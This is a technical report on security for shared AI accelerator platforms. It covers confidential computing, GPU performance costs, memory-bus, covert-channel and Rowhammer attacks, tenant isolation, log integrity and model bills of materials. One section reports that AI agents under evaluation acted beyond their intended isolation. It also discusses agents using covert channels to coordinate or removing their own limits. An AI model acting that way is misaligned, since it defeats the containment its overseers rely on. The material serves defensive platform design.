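Apple does not rely on confidential computing alone to keep out Google's administrators, partly because of side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from indirect signs such as timing or patterns of memory use. Apple therefore requires all the software, from the firmware and the host's operating system to the application, to be trustworthy and open to inspection. ETSI's design relies only on keeping the host's operating system out, so a flaw in that protection would expose the model to whatever the host is running. In *Powering the next era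 of Confidential AI*, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) report that Apple and Google developed open-source host software for the service so that outsiders can examine it.

Apple also keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, and no entry can be removed from it unnoticed. For components that could leak user data if compromised, software attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so an attacker who defeats one vendor's root of trust still has to defeat the other's. This is stronger than checking the processor and the GPU separately, with each vendor vouching only for its own part.

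Inside the protected environment, a separate process reads incoming network data first, and the service regularly replaces the software that answers requests. The keys are in another confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input. A flaw in the code that reads a malicious request therefore doesn't immediately expose the keys.

These measures show how much a designer can add to the basic mechanism, but the evidence for the Google deployment comes mostly from the companies that built it. Apple planned to introduce the protections gradually during a summer preview. Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) includes an outside examination by Ernst & Young of the system that provisions Private Cloud Compute. It covers the year to 30 April 2026, which ended before Apple announced the move to Google Cloud, so it provides little evidence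 of how well the new arrangement works. Apple has promised to publish the software and give researchers access to live servers, which should eventually provide better evidence.

Google has a similar service, Private AI Compute. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) describes adding a persistent memory that follows a user across devices. This lets an assistant remember earlier conversations, but it is more complex than Apple's first requirement, under which the server keeps nothing that could leak later. Stored memories need keys, access rules and reliable deletion for as long as they exist.

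### What it costs in speed

Operators have long worried that encryption would make AI too slow. Performance results from 2024 on Hopper H100 GPUs are a poor guide to current systems because the hardware now encrypts traffic between GPUs and developers have rewritten parts of the software.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) provides the most detailed recent measurements, comparing the same work on the same server with confidential mode on and off. NVIDIA published its own figures in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports much larger performance losses on two types of Blackwell GPU.

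The table gives the loss in output per second for inference and the extra time per step for training. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Measured by | Hardware | Model and workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, inference, modified software, up to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, inference, standard software | 34–39% |
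| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, inference, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, inference, answers of 2,048 tokens | 2.8–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, inference, answers of 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, inference, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 and RTX Pro 6000 | Language models, inference | 13–27% |
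| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Model with 41 billion parameters, training with 16-bit numbers | 13% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | The same model, training with 8-bit numbers | 24% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion parameters, training | 11% |

Protection barely slows the calculations themselves. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI, at 99.8% of its normal speed on a B300. Nearly all the slowdown comes from communication.

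Part of the cost arises each time the host gives the GPU a piece of work. Asad and Grunseid found that one such submission takes 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, because the command travels over an encrypted channel. This gives a simple estimate for a single GPU:

added time per step = number of submissions × about 12 microseconds

In a test with Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, the software made about 185 submissions in each step, which should add 2.2 milliseconds. The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79, and output fell by about a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Developers can avoid most of this loss by bundling many submissions into one. In a synthetic test, bundling cut the time in confidential mode from 2.41 times the normal time to 1.04 times.

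The 34–39% loss in the table has a related cause. Normally, the software copies each new token back to the host while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the GPU must wait for the copy to finish. Moving the copying to a separate worker restores the overlap and removes nearly all of the loss, but standard versions of the software didn't yet do this when Asad and Grunseid ran their tests. The software version can therefore matter more than the hardware, and a buyer should ask which version a supplier used to get its figures.

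Software cannot eliminate the slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs. On the B200s, encryption reduced the speed of direct transfers by 11–18%. How much this slows a model depends on how often its GPUs exchange data. They exchange a lot while processing the user's prompt and much less while generating each word of the answer, so encryption slows short answers the most. Using fewer GPUs also reduces the slowdown. With four GPUs instead of eight, encryption slowed MiniMax-M2.7 about half as much, and the model still produced 94% as many tokens.

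Yin and Wang's larger performance losses don't necessarily contradict the other results. They attribute most of the gap to the channel between the virtual machine and the GPU, and found that restoring saved conversation data through it can take more than twice as long. Asad and Grunseid recommend keeping the model and this data on the GPU to avoid such transfers. A service that stores many long conversations may not have enough GPU memory for this, so it is likely to lose more performance than the best figures suggest.

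All three sets of measurements come from companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but only two of the 14 inference workloads it tested reached that level. Still, a loss of a few percent is small for a company that could not otherwise put its model on someone else's server.

### Training across several accelerators

Protection slows training more because the GPUs exchange data throughout the run. With a 13% slowdown, a 30-day run takes almost 34 days. The 24% loss with 8-bit numbers is less worrying because, on this system, 8-bit training was slightly slower than 16-bit training even without protection. An operator could therefore choose 16-bit numbers over 8-bit ones without giving up speed.

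These figures apply to eight GPUs in one server, whereas the largest models train on many servers. Without confidential mode, a network card can transfer data directly to and from GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this on Blackwell, so data has to pass through the host at both ends. They didn't measure the effect, so their 11–13% isn't a reliable basis for planning a training run on thousands of GPUs.

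*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) examined a common way of dividing training among GPUs, in which each GPU learns from different data and the GPUs regularly combine their corrections to the model. These exchanges are frequent and large, and each one must be encrypted and decrypted. The study suggests changing how much data the GPUs send at a time, which only requires changing a setting in the training software.

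A newer standard, TDISP, should reduce the overhead of moving data between the host and the GPU. It lets a confidential virtual machine accept a device as part of its trusted area, so the device can reach protected memory without a bounce buffer. The processor, the GPU and any switch between them have to support the associated encryption. Tinfoil (2026) reports that support is also missing in software such as the Linux kernel. If network cards join the trusted area too, direct transfers between servers could become possible again.

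Confidential mode adds little other overhead. Asad and Grunseid found no increase in power use, and the mode reserved only 700 megabytes of a B200's 183 gigabytes of usable memory. Losing profiling tools may be a bigger nuisance, since engineers have to diagnose a slow model without seeing what the GPU is doing.

### Reading encrypted memory

TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt data before it leaves the processor for the memory modules, so someone who taps the wires sees only encrypted data. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix showed in *TEE.fail* that the encrypted data can still reveal secrets.

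The weakness, SC Media reported, is that the encryption is deterministic, so writing the same value to the same place twice produces the same encrypted result. An observer who sees enough of these repetitions can work out some of what the processor is doing, including operations that use secret keys.

The attacker needs physical access to the server to place a device between the processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment costs under $1,000. The researchers extracted cryptographic keys from both TDX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR5, the current type of memory. In some cases, these included the secret keys that sign attestation reports. Those signing keys came from fully updated machines that verifiers still trusted.

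Two other attacks that required physical access had appeared a few weeks earlier, both on the older DDR4 memory. Battering RAM used a device costing about $50 to defeat AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's SGX, an older technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. WireTap extracted an attestation key from SGX with equipment that cost about as much as TEE.fail's.

A stolen attestation key does more damage than a stolen model key, because the attacker can use it to sign false reports about other machines. Suppose a dishonest operator buys one genuine server, extracts its attestation key in private, and then rents out an unprotected server. The operator can sign a report describing the unprotected server as secure, and a model provider that accepts any genuine Intel or AMD key will release its model. Guards and cameras at the data centre wouldn't help, since nobody has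 to tamper with a machine there.

The researchers also used stolen keys to undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing. SecurityWeek reported that the attack falsifies the processor evidence the GPU depends on, so an AI workload can run with no protection. The attack doesn't extract any secret from the GPU.

Some attacks work without physical access. Unmitigated Risk's timeline includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that recovered model weights by observing changes in encrypted memory. It also lists a flaw Google disclosed in February 2025 that let an attacker load malicious microcode (the processor's internal instructions) on AMD systems with SEV-SNP. Manufacturers can often correct such faults with an update. AMD has added Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but TEE.fail gets around it by reading signals from the wires instead.

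### Do physical attacks fall outside the threat model?

AMD replied to TEE.fail on 28 October 2025, saying in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. According to SC Media, Intel doesn't plan one either.

NVIDIA's position is less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" but list protection against basic ones as a goal, and their example of a basic attack is a device on the PCIe or DDR memory connection that leaks data. They wrote this two months before TEE.fail, which uses such a device. Although NVIDIA could reasonably reply that Intel and AMD are responsible for the server's main memory, a tenant buys protection for the whole system, and NVIDIA's GPUs cannot provide that without an Intel or AMD processor.

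There are good reasons to exclude physical attacks. Far more people can attack a server over the internet than can open its case, and confidential computing makes remote attacks much harder. It also stops an administrator from remotely copying a thousand customers' data with one command. An attacker with a memory probe has to work on one server at a time, at some risk of being caught. Stronger memory encryption would probably also need extra memory and bandwidth, which every customer would pay for.

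This argument holds only when the tenant trusts whoever controls the building. An operator who wants to attack the tenant can choose the technicians, switch off the cameras and take a server out of service for a week. Having to buy $1,000 of equipment would not deter someone who wants a model that cost millions to train.

| Where the server is | Who can open it | Does the exclusion make sense? |
|---|---|---|
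| The model provider's own data centre | The provider's staff | Yes, if the building is secure |
| A large cloud company's data centre | The company's technicians | Mostly, if the tenant trusts the company but not every administrator |
| A small or unfamiliar operator's data centre | People the tenant knows little about | Only if the tenant can check physical security |
| A foreign data centre, where the tenant fears the local government | Anyone the government sends | No |
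| A customer's premises or an unattended edge site | The customer, or a thief | No |

Manufacturers sell confidential computing for both the upper and lower rows of this table. NVIDIA advertises confidential virtual machines as protection "even from the host infrastructure provider". The article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* criticises large and small companies for making exaggerated promises about these products. The criticism is fair where an advertisement promises protection from the provider but a technical document excludes the attacks the provider could most easily carry out.

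On 21 October 2026, NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, as reported in Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). It lets developers of leading AI models use dedicated servers in other companies' data centres. The developer operates and verifies the environment, and the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary. Removing the provider's hypervisor eliminates many possible software attacks. But the provider can still physically access the servers, and this becomes one of its best remaining ways to reach the model.

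Tenants can reduce the risk by accepting attestation only from particular machines. Apple introduced its hardware ledger to counter tampering in the supply chain, but a list of approved machines can also stop an attacker from using a key stolen from a server that isn't on the list. The list doesn't protect against an operator who opens an approved server. To guard against that, the tenant needs control over physical access, such as locked cages, seals that show tampering, and its own staff or an independent inspector on site. A tenant with a very valuable model should keep it out of any data centre that can't offer these controls.

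## How are tenants sharing an accelerator kept apart?

A tenant that rents part of an accelerator has to worry about the other customers on the same chip, who can run their own code there. ETSI's 2026 specification therefore requires platforms to offer an accelerator isolation service. Assuming that the provisions printed under examples are binding, the service has to do four things:

- reserve each tenant's resources for that tenant alone;
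- keep each tenant within a quota set in advance;
- restrict access to a limited group, with administrators subject to the restriction too;
- separate tenants' network traffic when they use accelerators remotely.

ETSI explained in 2023 that the quota also confines a security problem to one tenant's share. But the description of the isolation module mentions only processors and memory space. A supplier could therefore leave memory bandwidth, the rate at which programs read and write memory, unlimited, and one tenant could slow down the others without exceeding its quota.

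Keeping tenants' traffic separate matters when an application on one server uses a GPU in another, because its prompts and weights cross a network that other tenants may share.

Hardware-based isolation is only a recommendation. ETSI describes it as giving one party exclusive use of certain processors and memory, instead of having several parties take turns. The mandatory rule that no tenant may use another's resources also seems to forbid taking turns. If it did, the recommendation would add very little, so a supplier can reasonably argue that the rule lets tenants take turns if they cannot reach one another's data.

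### Four ways to share

In time slicing, the GPU runs one tenant's programs at a time and switches between tenants. Software partitioning, such as NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS), lets several tenants' programs run at the same time and uses software to keep their memory apart. Hardware partitioning, which NVIDIA calls Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), divides the chip itself into instances. The operator can also give each tenant a whole device.

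The table compares the four methods, using the MIG user guide from NVIDIA (2025) and a technical brief on virtual GPUs from NVIDIA.

| Method | Processors | Memory space | Caches and memory bandwidth | Most tenants per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time slicing | Everyone's, in turns | A fixed share each, with virtual GPUs | Shared | 10 on a 40 GB A100, with 4 GB each |
| Software partitioning (MPS) | Shared, with optional percentage limits | Protected, but from a common pool | Shared | 48 |
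| Hardware partitioning (MIG) | Separate | Separate | Separate | 7 |
| Whole device | One tenant's | One tenant's | One tenant's | 1 |

MPS is a poor choice for tenants who don't trust each other. NVIDIA intends it for programs that cooperate, and an error in one can bring down the others. ETSI advises in an informative annex that an error or a malicious user in one tenant's share should not affect anyone else's. Because that advice isn't binding, a supplier could run such tenants together under MPS and still claim to conform.

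MIG avoids this problem but is less flexible. An operator can repartition a GPU only when the affected part is idle. In the 2025 version, an instance also couldn't exchange data directly with another GPU, which made MIG unsuitable for models that need several GPUs. Switching MIG on requires administrator rights. Creating and deleting instances does too by default, but NVIDIA lets operators delegate these tasks to ordinary users. Operators shouldn't delegate them to tenants, because tenants could then change the boundaries meant to contain them.

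Giving each tenant a whole device provides the strongest separation but wastes the most capacity. If a tenant's model needs only a tenth of a GPU, either the tenant or the operator pays for the unused nine tenths.

### Dividing 80 GB among seven tenants

NVIDIA's H100, for example, supports hardware partitioning through MIG, which divides its 80 GB of memory into eight 10 GB slices and its processors into seven slices. The smallest instance, called 1g.10gb, combines one slice of each. Seven tenants can have one each, which uses all the processors and leaves the last 10 GB of memory idle.

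The table shows what happens when an operator fills the GPU with instances of one size, based on NVIDIA's *Supported MIG Profiles*.

| Instance | Memory each | Share of processors each | Most instances | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1g.10gb | 10 GB | 1/7 | 7 | 10 GB |
| 1g.20gb | 20 GB | 1/7 | 4 | 3/7 of the processors |
| 2g.20gb | 20 GB | 2/7 | 3 | 20 GB and 1/7 of the processors |
| 3g.40gb | 40 GB | 3/7 | 2 | 1/7 of the processors |
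| 7g.80gb | 80 GB | All | 1 | Nothing |

Suppose each tenant wants to run a model with seven billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes 14 GB and doesn't fit in the smallest instance. At one byte, it takes 7 GB and leaves 3 GB for conversations and intermediate results. If the tenants choose two bytes per parameter, the operator can serve only four of them on this GPU.

Each of the seven instances has its own part of the second-level cache, its own memory controllers and its own paths to memory, so a tenant that floods its memory with requests doesn't slow down the others. But all seven depend on the same driver, host connection, power supply and cooling.

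An operator can also subdivide an instance into what NVIDIA calls compute instances, which have their own processors but share the parent instance's memory. Tenants within the same parent instance have much weaker protection from each other, so a tenant who buys "a MIG instance" should check which type it is getting.

### Leaks between partitions

Researchers have found exceptions to the isolation that NVIDIA and AWS claim for MIG instances. NVIDIA advertises the instances as "fully isolated", and AWS tells customers in *Use multi-instance GPUs (MIG) with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* that a workload on one instance cannot affect a workload on another.

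According to the survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature did not properly divide the last level of the buffer that stores recent translations of programs' memory addresses into physical locations. Programs in different instances could use this buffer as a covert channel, a way of passing messages through a component that isn't meant for communication.

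*PAGE404* (2026) describes further leaks on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a general-purpose processor with a GPU. The GH200 has hardware that helps move data between the two processors' memories, and all MIG instances share part of it. The researchers used the resulting delays to send 8,100 bits a second from one instance to another, with 4% errors. They also used the delays to identify which workload a neighbour was running without its cooperation, with around 90% accuracy or better, and to estimate the length of the text a language model was processing, with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

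The covert channel's speed limits what an attacker can steal through it. Ignoring errors, a 32-byte encryption key would take about 0.03 seconds to send, while 10 GB of model weights would take 114 days. The channel is therefore a serious threat to keys but a slight one to large models. The attacker also needs a malicious program inside the victim's instance to send the data.

Read strictly, the rule that reserves resources for one tenant would forbid tenants from sharing components like these. But it probably wouldn't have stopped either leak, because ETSI doesn't require suppliers to look for covert channels, and a supplier may not know that one exists. The recommended hardware isolation wouldn't have helped, since MIG already provides it.

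Giving each tenant a whole device removes both leaks, but *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) describes covert and side channels between separate GPUs in the same server. It proposes that operators monitor the links between GPUs for unusual traffic.

### Data left in memory

In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. These GPUs did not clear a small, fast memory inside their processors between programs, so one program could read data left by the previous one.

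The researchers demonstrated the flaw by reconstructing a chatbot's answers. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a model with seven billion parameters leaked about 181 MB per query. The NVIDIA GPUs they tested were not vulnerable. Apple fixed the flaw in some newer chips, and AMD planned an optional mode that would clear the memory.

No mandatory provision would clearly have prevented this. The isolation service reserves a resource while it belongs to a tenant, but the specification has no rule about clearing it before another tenant uses it. ETSI's threat analysis covers incomplete erasure only for data in storage. Exclusive hardware would have protected tenants running at the same time, but not a tenant whose processors later went to someone else. A buyer should ask the supplier to clear every memory in the accelerator, including the small ones inside its processors, before another tenant can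 use it.

### Escaping from a container

Some failures bypass the accelerator's partitions. In July 2025, the cloud security company Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. A malicious container could take control of the host and reach the models and data of every other tenant on it. NVIDIA gave the flaw a severity score of 9.0 out of 10 and fixed it in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit.

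The isolation service would not have stopped this attack, because the flaw was in host software. The general rule of least privilege could have limited the damage if the supplier had applied it to the toolkit, which ran partly with administrator rights. The update provisions taken from ETSI's consumer-device standard help only once a fix exists.

Wiz advised operators to add a stronger barrier between tenants than containers, such as a virtual machine. This is good advice for any platform that accepts containers from strangers. If each tenant has a separate virtual machine, an attacker who escapes from a container still has to get out of the virtual machine.

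### Faults in accelerator memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. Rapid, repeated access to one row can disturb the charge in a neighbouring row and change a bit there, an effect called Rowhammer. An attacker can therefore alter data without permission to access it.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 with 48 GB of memory. They assumed that the attacker and the victim took turns using the card and that error-correcting code (ECC), which detects and repairs changed bits, was off. They could change only eight bits in the four areas of memory they tested.

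Changing one bit was enough to cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.02%. The tested models stored each weight as a 16-bit number, in which five bits set the scale. Changing the highest of those five from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical small weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. The researchers tried four of the eight bits on five models. Two destroyed the accuracy of every model, while the other two landed in less important parts of a weight and did almost no harm.

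Researchers soon found ways to change many more bits. The table gives figures that Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) compiled in *GPUThor* for the A6000 with ECC off.

| Attack | Changed bits per GB | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Destroyed the accuracy of AI models |
| GeForge | 18 | Gave the attacker administrator rights on the host |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Did the same even with the host's protection against rogue devices switched on |
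| GDDRHammer | 758 | Gave administrator rights, with far more changed bits |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Gave administrator rights even with ECC on |

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers to turn on ECC, as TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reported. This was reasonable advice in 2025, because ECC could repair the single changed bits that the attack produced, and Lin and colleagues measured a slowdown of only 3–10% in AI applications.

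GPUThor defeated this protection by changing two or three bits close together, which the A6000's ECC cannot repair. With ECC on, the attack crashed the card about once an hour. Recovery in a cloud can take up to 20 minutes, so an attacker could keep a card out of service up to a third of the time. The researchers also gained administrator rights on the host. They spent four days on preparation and then took control of memory in under two minutes.

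The attack worked on all four workstation GPU models the team targeted, from the A4000 to the A6000. It didn't work on the GPUs they tested that use high-bandwidth memory, the type in large data-centre accelerators such as the H100. This is reassuring for most large AI platforms but doesn't prove their memory is safe. Some newer memory chips correct errors internally, which can hide changed bits from researchers without preventing every attack.

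A ban on accessing another tenant's memory doesn't stop Rowhammer, because the attacker accesses only their own. The recommended hardware isolation would have stopped GPUHammer from damaging another tenant's model, since MIG gives each instance separate memory channels. But the A6000 doesn't support MIG, so its operator would have to give each tenant a whole card. Even giving each tenant a whole card doesn't prevent the later attacks from taking over the host, because they can start from an ordinary program run by the card's only user. No mandatory provision addresses that risk directly.

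Operators can still make the attacks harder. They should keep ECC on and stop tenants from switching it off. Some cloud companies let tenants do this in 2025. Operators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although Lin and colleagues found that the A6000's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. ETSI's recommendation on accelerator monitoring gives temperature and power as examples of things to track, and error counts would be a useful addition.

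NVIDIA published new guidance on GPUThor in August 2026. OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026), a notice for operators of shared research computers, notes that the attack has no CVE number. An operator who looks only for numbered vulnerabilities could miss it. A lasting fix probably requires new hardware, such as memory that counts accesses to each row and refreshes neighbouring rows before their bits flip.

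### When the workload is the adversary

The Rowhammer attacks all require permission to run ordinary programs on a GPU, which a hosted model that can write and execute code may also have. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had acted beyond their intended isolation in July. ETSI wrote its isolation rules to protect tenants from one another, so the rules may not cover a tenant's own software acting against the tenant's wishes.

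Some of the rules work whether a person or a model wrote the code. A hardware boundary blocks forbidden memory access in either case, and a quota limits how much computing power an agent can obtain, as long as the agent can't change the quota.

The isolation service's main weakness is that it separates tenants from each other but doesn't separate a single tenant's programs. A company that tests a thousand agents on its own platform may count as one tenant, so all the agents could share an account, a quota and a network without breaking the service's rules. Access control doesn't solve this, because an agent that uses its tenant's credentials looks like an authorised user.

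The rule on network traffic is similarly limited. It separates tenants who use remote accelerators but doesn't restrict which outside computers a tenant's program can contact. ETSI separately restricts who may receive AI data, which should stop an agent from sending model weights to an unknown server, but not from misusing an approved one. The optional traffic control and model monitoring would help more.

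Covert channels also matter more when the workload is the adversary. A human tenant attacking another must first plant a program on the victim's side, but two agents that a company has put in separate instances to keep them from cooperating may already be willing to communicate. The channel in *PAGE404* could carry about 1,000 characters a second, more than enough for instructions. Agents that must not communicate therefore need separate devices, preferably in separate servers.

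There is a good argument for leaving the platform's rules as they are. The tenant chooses what to run, so the operator can hold it responsible for any damage, which gives the tenant a reason to control its agents. The operator also can't judge what each agent is supposed to do. But liability applies only after the damage is done, which may be too late for other tenants or for outsiders who have no contract with the operator or the tenant. Confidential computing makes early detection harder still, because it also hides a misbehaving agent from the operator.

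A better approach is to treat each untrusted agent, or each group of agents that may work together, as a separate tenant with its own virtual machine, credentials and quota, and to block outgoing connections unless the task needs them. The company should keep the controls for these limits on a different machine that the agents have no credentials for. Otherwise, an agent that gains control of its own server could also remove its own limits.

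## How does a platform keep reliable records and recover a training run?

When isolation or another protection fails, the operator has to find out what happened and repair the damage. ETSI's 2026 specification requires a log service, because an intruder who controls a server can usually edit its logs. It also requires platforms that train models to be able to recover an interrupted run, which may represent weeks of work. It recommends but does not require the model bill of materials, which records what went into each model.

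### What the log service does

The platform keeps an audit log of events concerning AI assets, while the log service stores logs that users send to it. In 2023 ETSI expected the users' logs to come from AI applications and from each stage of making a model, such as collecting data, cleaning it and training. Administrators, maintenance staff and government inspectors might need to read these logs later, for example to decide who was responsible for a harmful error.

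In the 2023 report's procedure, an application sends its log files to a log protection module, which converts them to a common format and stores them. The module then calculates a verification value from the files and saves it as a baseline. When someone asks for the logs, the module repeats the calculation and compares the result with the baseline.

The baseline is calculated after the files are converted, so it covers only the converted files. If the converter drops an entry, the logs will still pass every later check, so an application should keep a hash of each original file. The procedure also returns the logs only "if verification succeeds" and has no step for a failure, which is when an investigator most needs to see them. A module should return the files even if verification fails and mark the ones that failed.

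The 2026 specification only recommends checking the logs' integrity. A supplier can conform by restricting access to the logs, as long as the restrictions also apply to administrators. But somebody has to manage those restrictions, and without an integrity check nobody would notice if that person changed a log.

### Finding an altered file with a Merkle tree

For large numbers of logs, ETSI suggests a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of many files into a single value, the root. The module first hashes each file. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this step until only the root is left.

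Suppose there are four log files, and the hash function is the toy one from the measured boot example, which keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. An attacker then alters file C.

| Value | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| File A | 21 | 21 |
| File B | 43 | 43 |
| File C | 65 | 66 |
| File D | 87 | 87 |
| A and B | 2143 ÷ 97, remainder 09 | 2143 ÷ 97, remainder 09 |
| C and D | 6587 ÷ 97, remainder 88 | 6687 ÷ 97, remainder 91 |
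| Root | 0988 ÷ 97, remainder 18 | 0991 ÷ 97, remainder 21 |

The root is now 21 instead of 18, so something has changed, and the verifier works down the tree to find it. The value for A and B is still 09, so neither file has changed. The value for C and D has changed from 88 to 91, and of those two files, only C has a new fingerprint.

The root also depends on the order of the files. If the attacker swapped C and D without editing either, the root would be 62. Order matters in logs because an investigator often needs to know whether an administrator logged in before or after a file disappeared.

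With four files, the module could just as easily keep a list of hashes. The tree is more useful with a million files, when each file is still only 20 levels from the root. To check one file, an inspector needs that file, the root and about 20 other hashes, and doesn't have to read anyone else's logs.

### Why the root has to be somewhere else

An attacker who controls the log server can alter file C, recalculate the tree and replace the stored root, 18, with 21. Every later check would then succeed, so the root has to be stored somewhere the attacker cannot write.

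ETSI lists several places to keep records, including a security chip, a trusted execution environment, a blockchain, a remote server, a cloud service and an encrypted local disk. The local disk is the weakest choice, because encryption does little against an attacker who controls the machine writing to it. A server run by another organisation is much better, because the attacker would have to break into that server as well.

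The remote server has to keep every root it receives. Each new batch of log entries produces a new root, so if the server kept only the latest one, an attacker could rewrite last month's logs and send in the resulting root as an ordinary update. An attacker can also change new entries until the module sends a root that covers them, which could take up to an hour if it sends roots hourly.

It's also worth sending the individual file hashes. If an attacker overwrites all the values stored on the log server, the verifier can detect the change because the result no longer matches the remote root, but it needs a trustworthy copy of the original hashes to tell which file is wrong.

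A Merkle tree cannot detect an entry that was false from the start or an event that was never logged. Suppose an attacker who controls the training program loads a poisoned dataset and logs the name of the clean one. Every check of the tree will pass, because nobody has changed the entry since it was logged. To find either problem, an investigator has to compare logs from independent sources. For example, the storage server's own log might show that it delivered a different file.

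### The model bill of materials

A model bill of materials lists what went into a model, whereas a log records events. According to ETSI, it can include the training and test datasets, the earlier model the developer started from, the new model's structure, and properties such as its accuracy. It can also name the servers that trained the model and the organisation that tested it. If someone later finds poisoned text in a public dataset, a company can use these records to find which of its models were trained on that dataset.

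*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) gives a sample record for a model that predicts cancer risk. The record has a version number and a hash for the model, names "Cancer Registry Dataset v5" as the source of the training data, and lists an NVIDIA A100 as the inference hardware. The dataset's entry gives a name and an identification number. Both would stay the same if someone edited the data, so an entry like this also needs a hash of the dataset.

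A platform that offers the service must prove that the record is authentic. The training application sends the information to the model bill of materials module, which passes it to an integrity protection module. The integrity protection module calculates a hash value or signatures, and the bill of materials module packages the result as a proof manifest and returns it to the application.

A signature shows that a record came from a platform holding a particular key, provided that the platform protects the key. ETSI requires this protection and recommends hardware for it. A hash alone would be poor proof of origin, because anyone who forges a record can also calculate its hash.

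Even a valid signature proves only what the platform received. A developer who trained on stolen data can submit a record that leaves it out, and the platform will sign it. But the platform can observe some facts itself, such as the hashes of the files it loaded and the servers it used. A more useful manifest would separate these facts from the developer's statements, so a reader knows which entries depend on the developer's honesty.

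### No settled format

ETSI bases its outline on version 1.7 of CycloneDX, a format from the software security foundation OWASP, and names SPDX 3.0 as another option. Both formats originally listed the components of ordinary software. ETSI leaves others to define the structure of the entries and the format of the proof manifest, and accepts that the manifest needs a standard before the record can be widely used. Until then, a buyer's software may be unable to read a supplier's proof.

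*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) explains why formats for listing software components were not enough. They have no natural place for a dataset's quality and origin or a developer's training settings. Models also have complicated histories, because one company may train a model, a second may adapt it and a third may adapt it again. Each step adds components and possibly legal obligations.

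A record can follow a common format and still contain little useful information. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) describes an OWASP tool that produces CycloneDX records for models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing them. The tool collects the licence, configuration and description that the publisher has posted, so it can't recover anything the publisher left out, such as an undisclosed dataset. The study also checked that each record was readable and had the expected fields, but a record with little information can pass such a check. ETSI proposes recording the ingredients during training, which avoids these omissions if the developer cooperates.

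### How the record can help an attacker

ETSI warns that the record can make a model easier to attack. For example, if it names a freely available model as the starting point, an attacker can download that model, develop misleading inputs on it in private and try them on the real target. If it names the websites that supplied the training data, an attacker knows where to plant poisoned text for the next version. An attacker could also edit the record to deceive the people who rely on it.

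ETSI's remedy is to include only what the application needs and to divide the entries into public ones, which anyone may read, and private ones, which need access control and encryption. ETSI doesn't specify which entries belong in each group. The model's name, version, hash and licence seem safe to publish, while the data sources, the starting model and the training servers are more sensitive.

The division creates a problem for customers, who need some of the same information to protect themselves. A customer who doesn't know which model a product is based on cannot tell whether a newly discovered flaw in that model affects the product.

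The developer could also put all the entries in a Merkle tree, sign the root, and publish the public entries with only the hashes of the private ones. An auditor who later sees a private entry could check that it belongs to the signed record, so the developer could not substitute a more convenient entry after an incident. The developer would have to add a random number to each private entry before hashing it. Otherwise a competitor could hash the names of well-known models until one matched.

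### Detecting a failed training run

Large training jobs usually need all their accelerators to work at the same time, so one broken part can stop thousands of others. ETSI requires the recovery service to detect faults in chips, servers and the network. The 2023 reference design has separate monitors for the hardware, the system software and the training program. A platform needs both lists, because ETSI's mandatory list leaves out the training program and the 2023 design covers little of the network beyond each server's network card.

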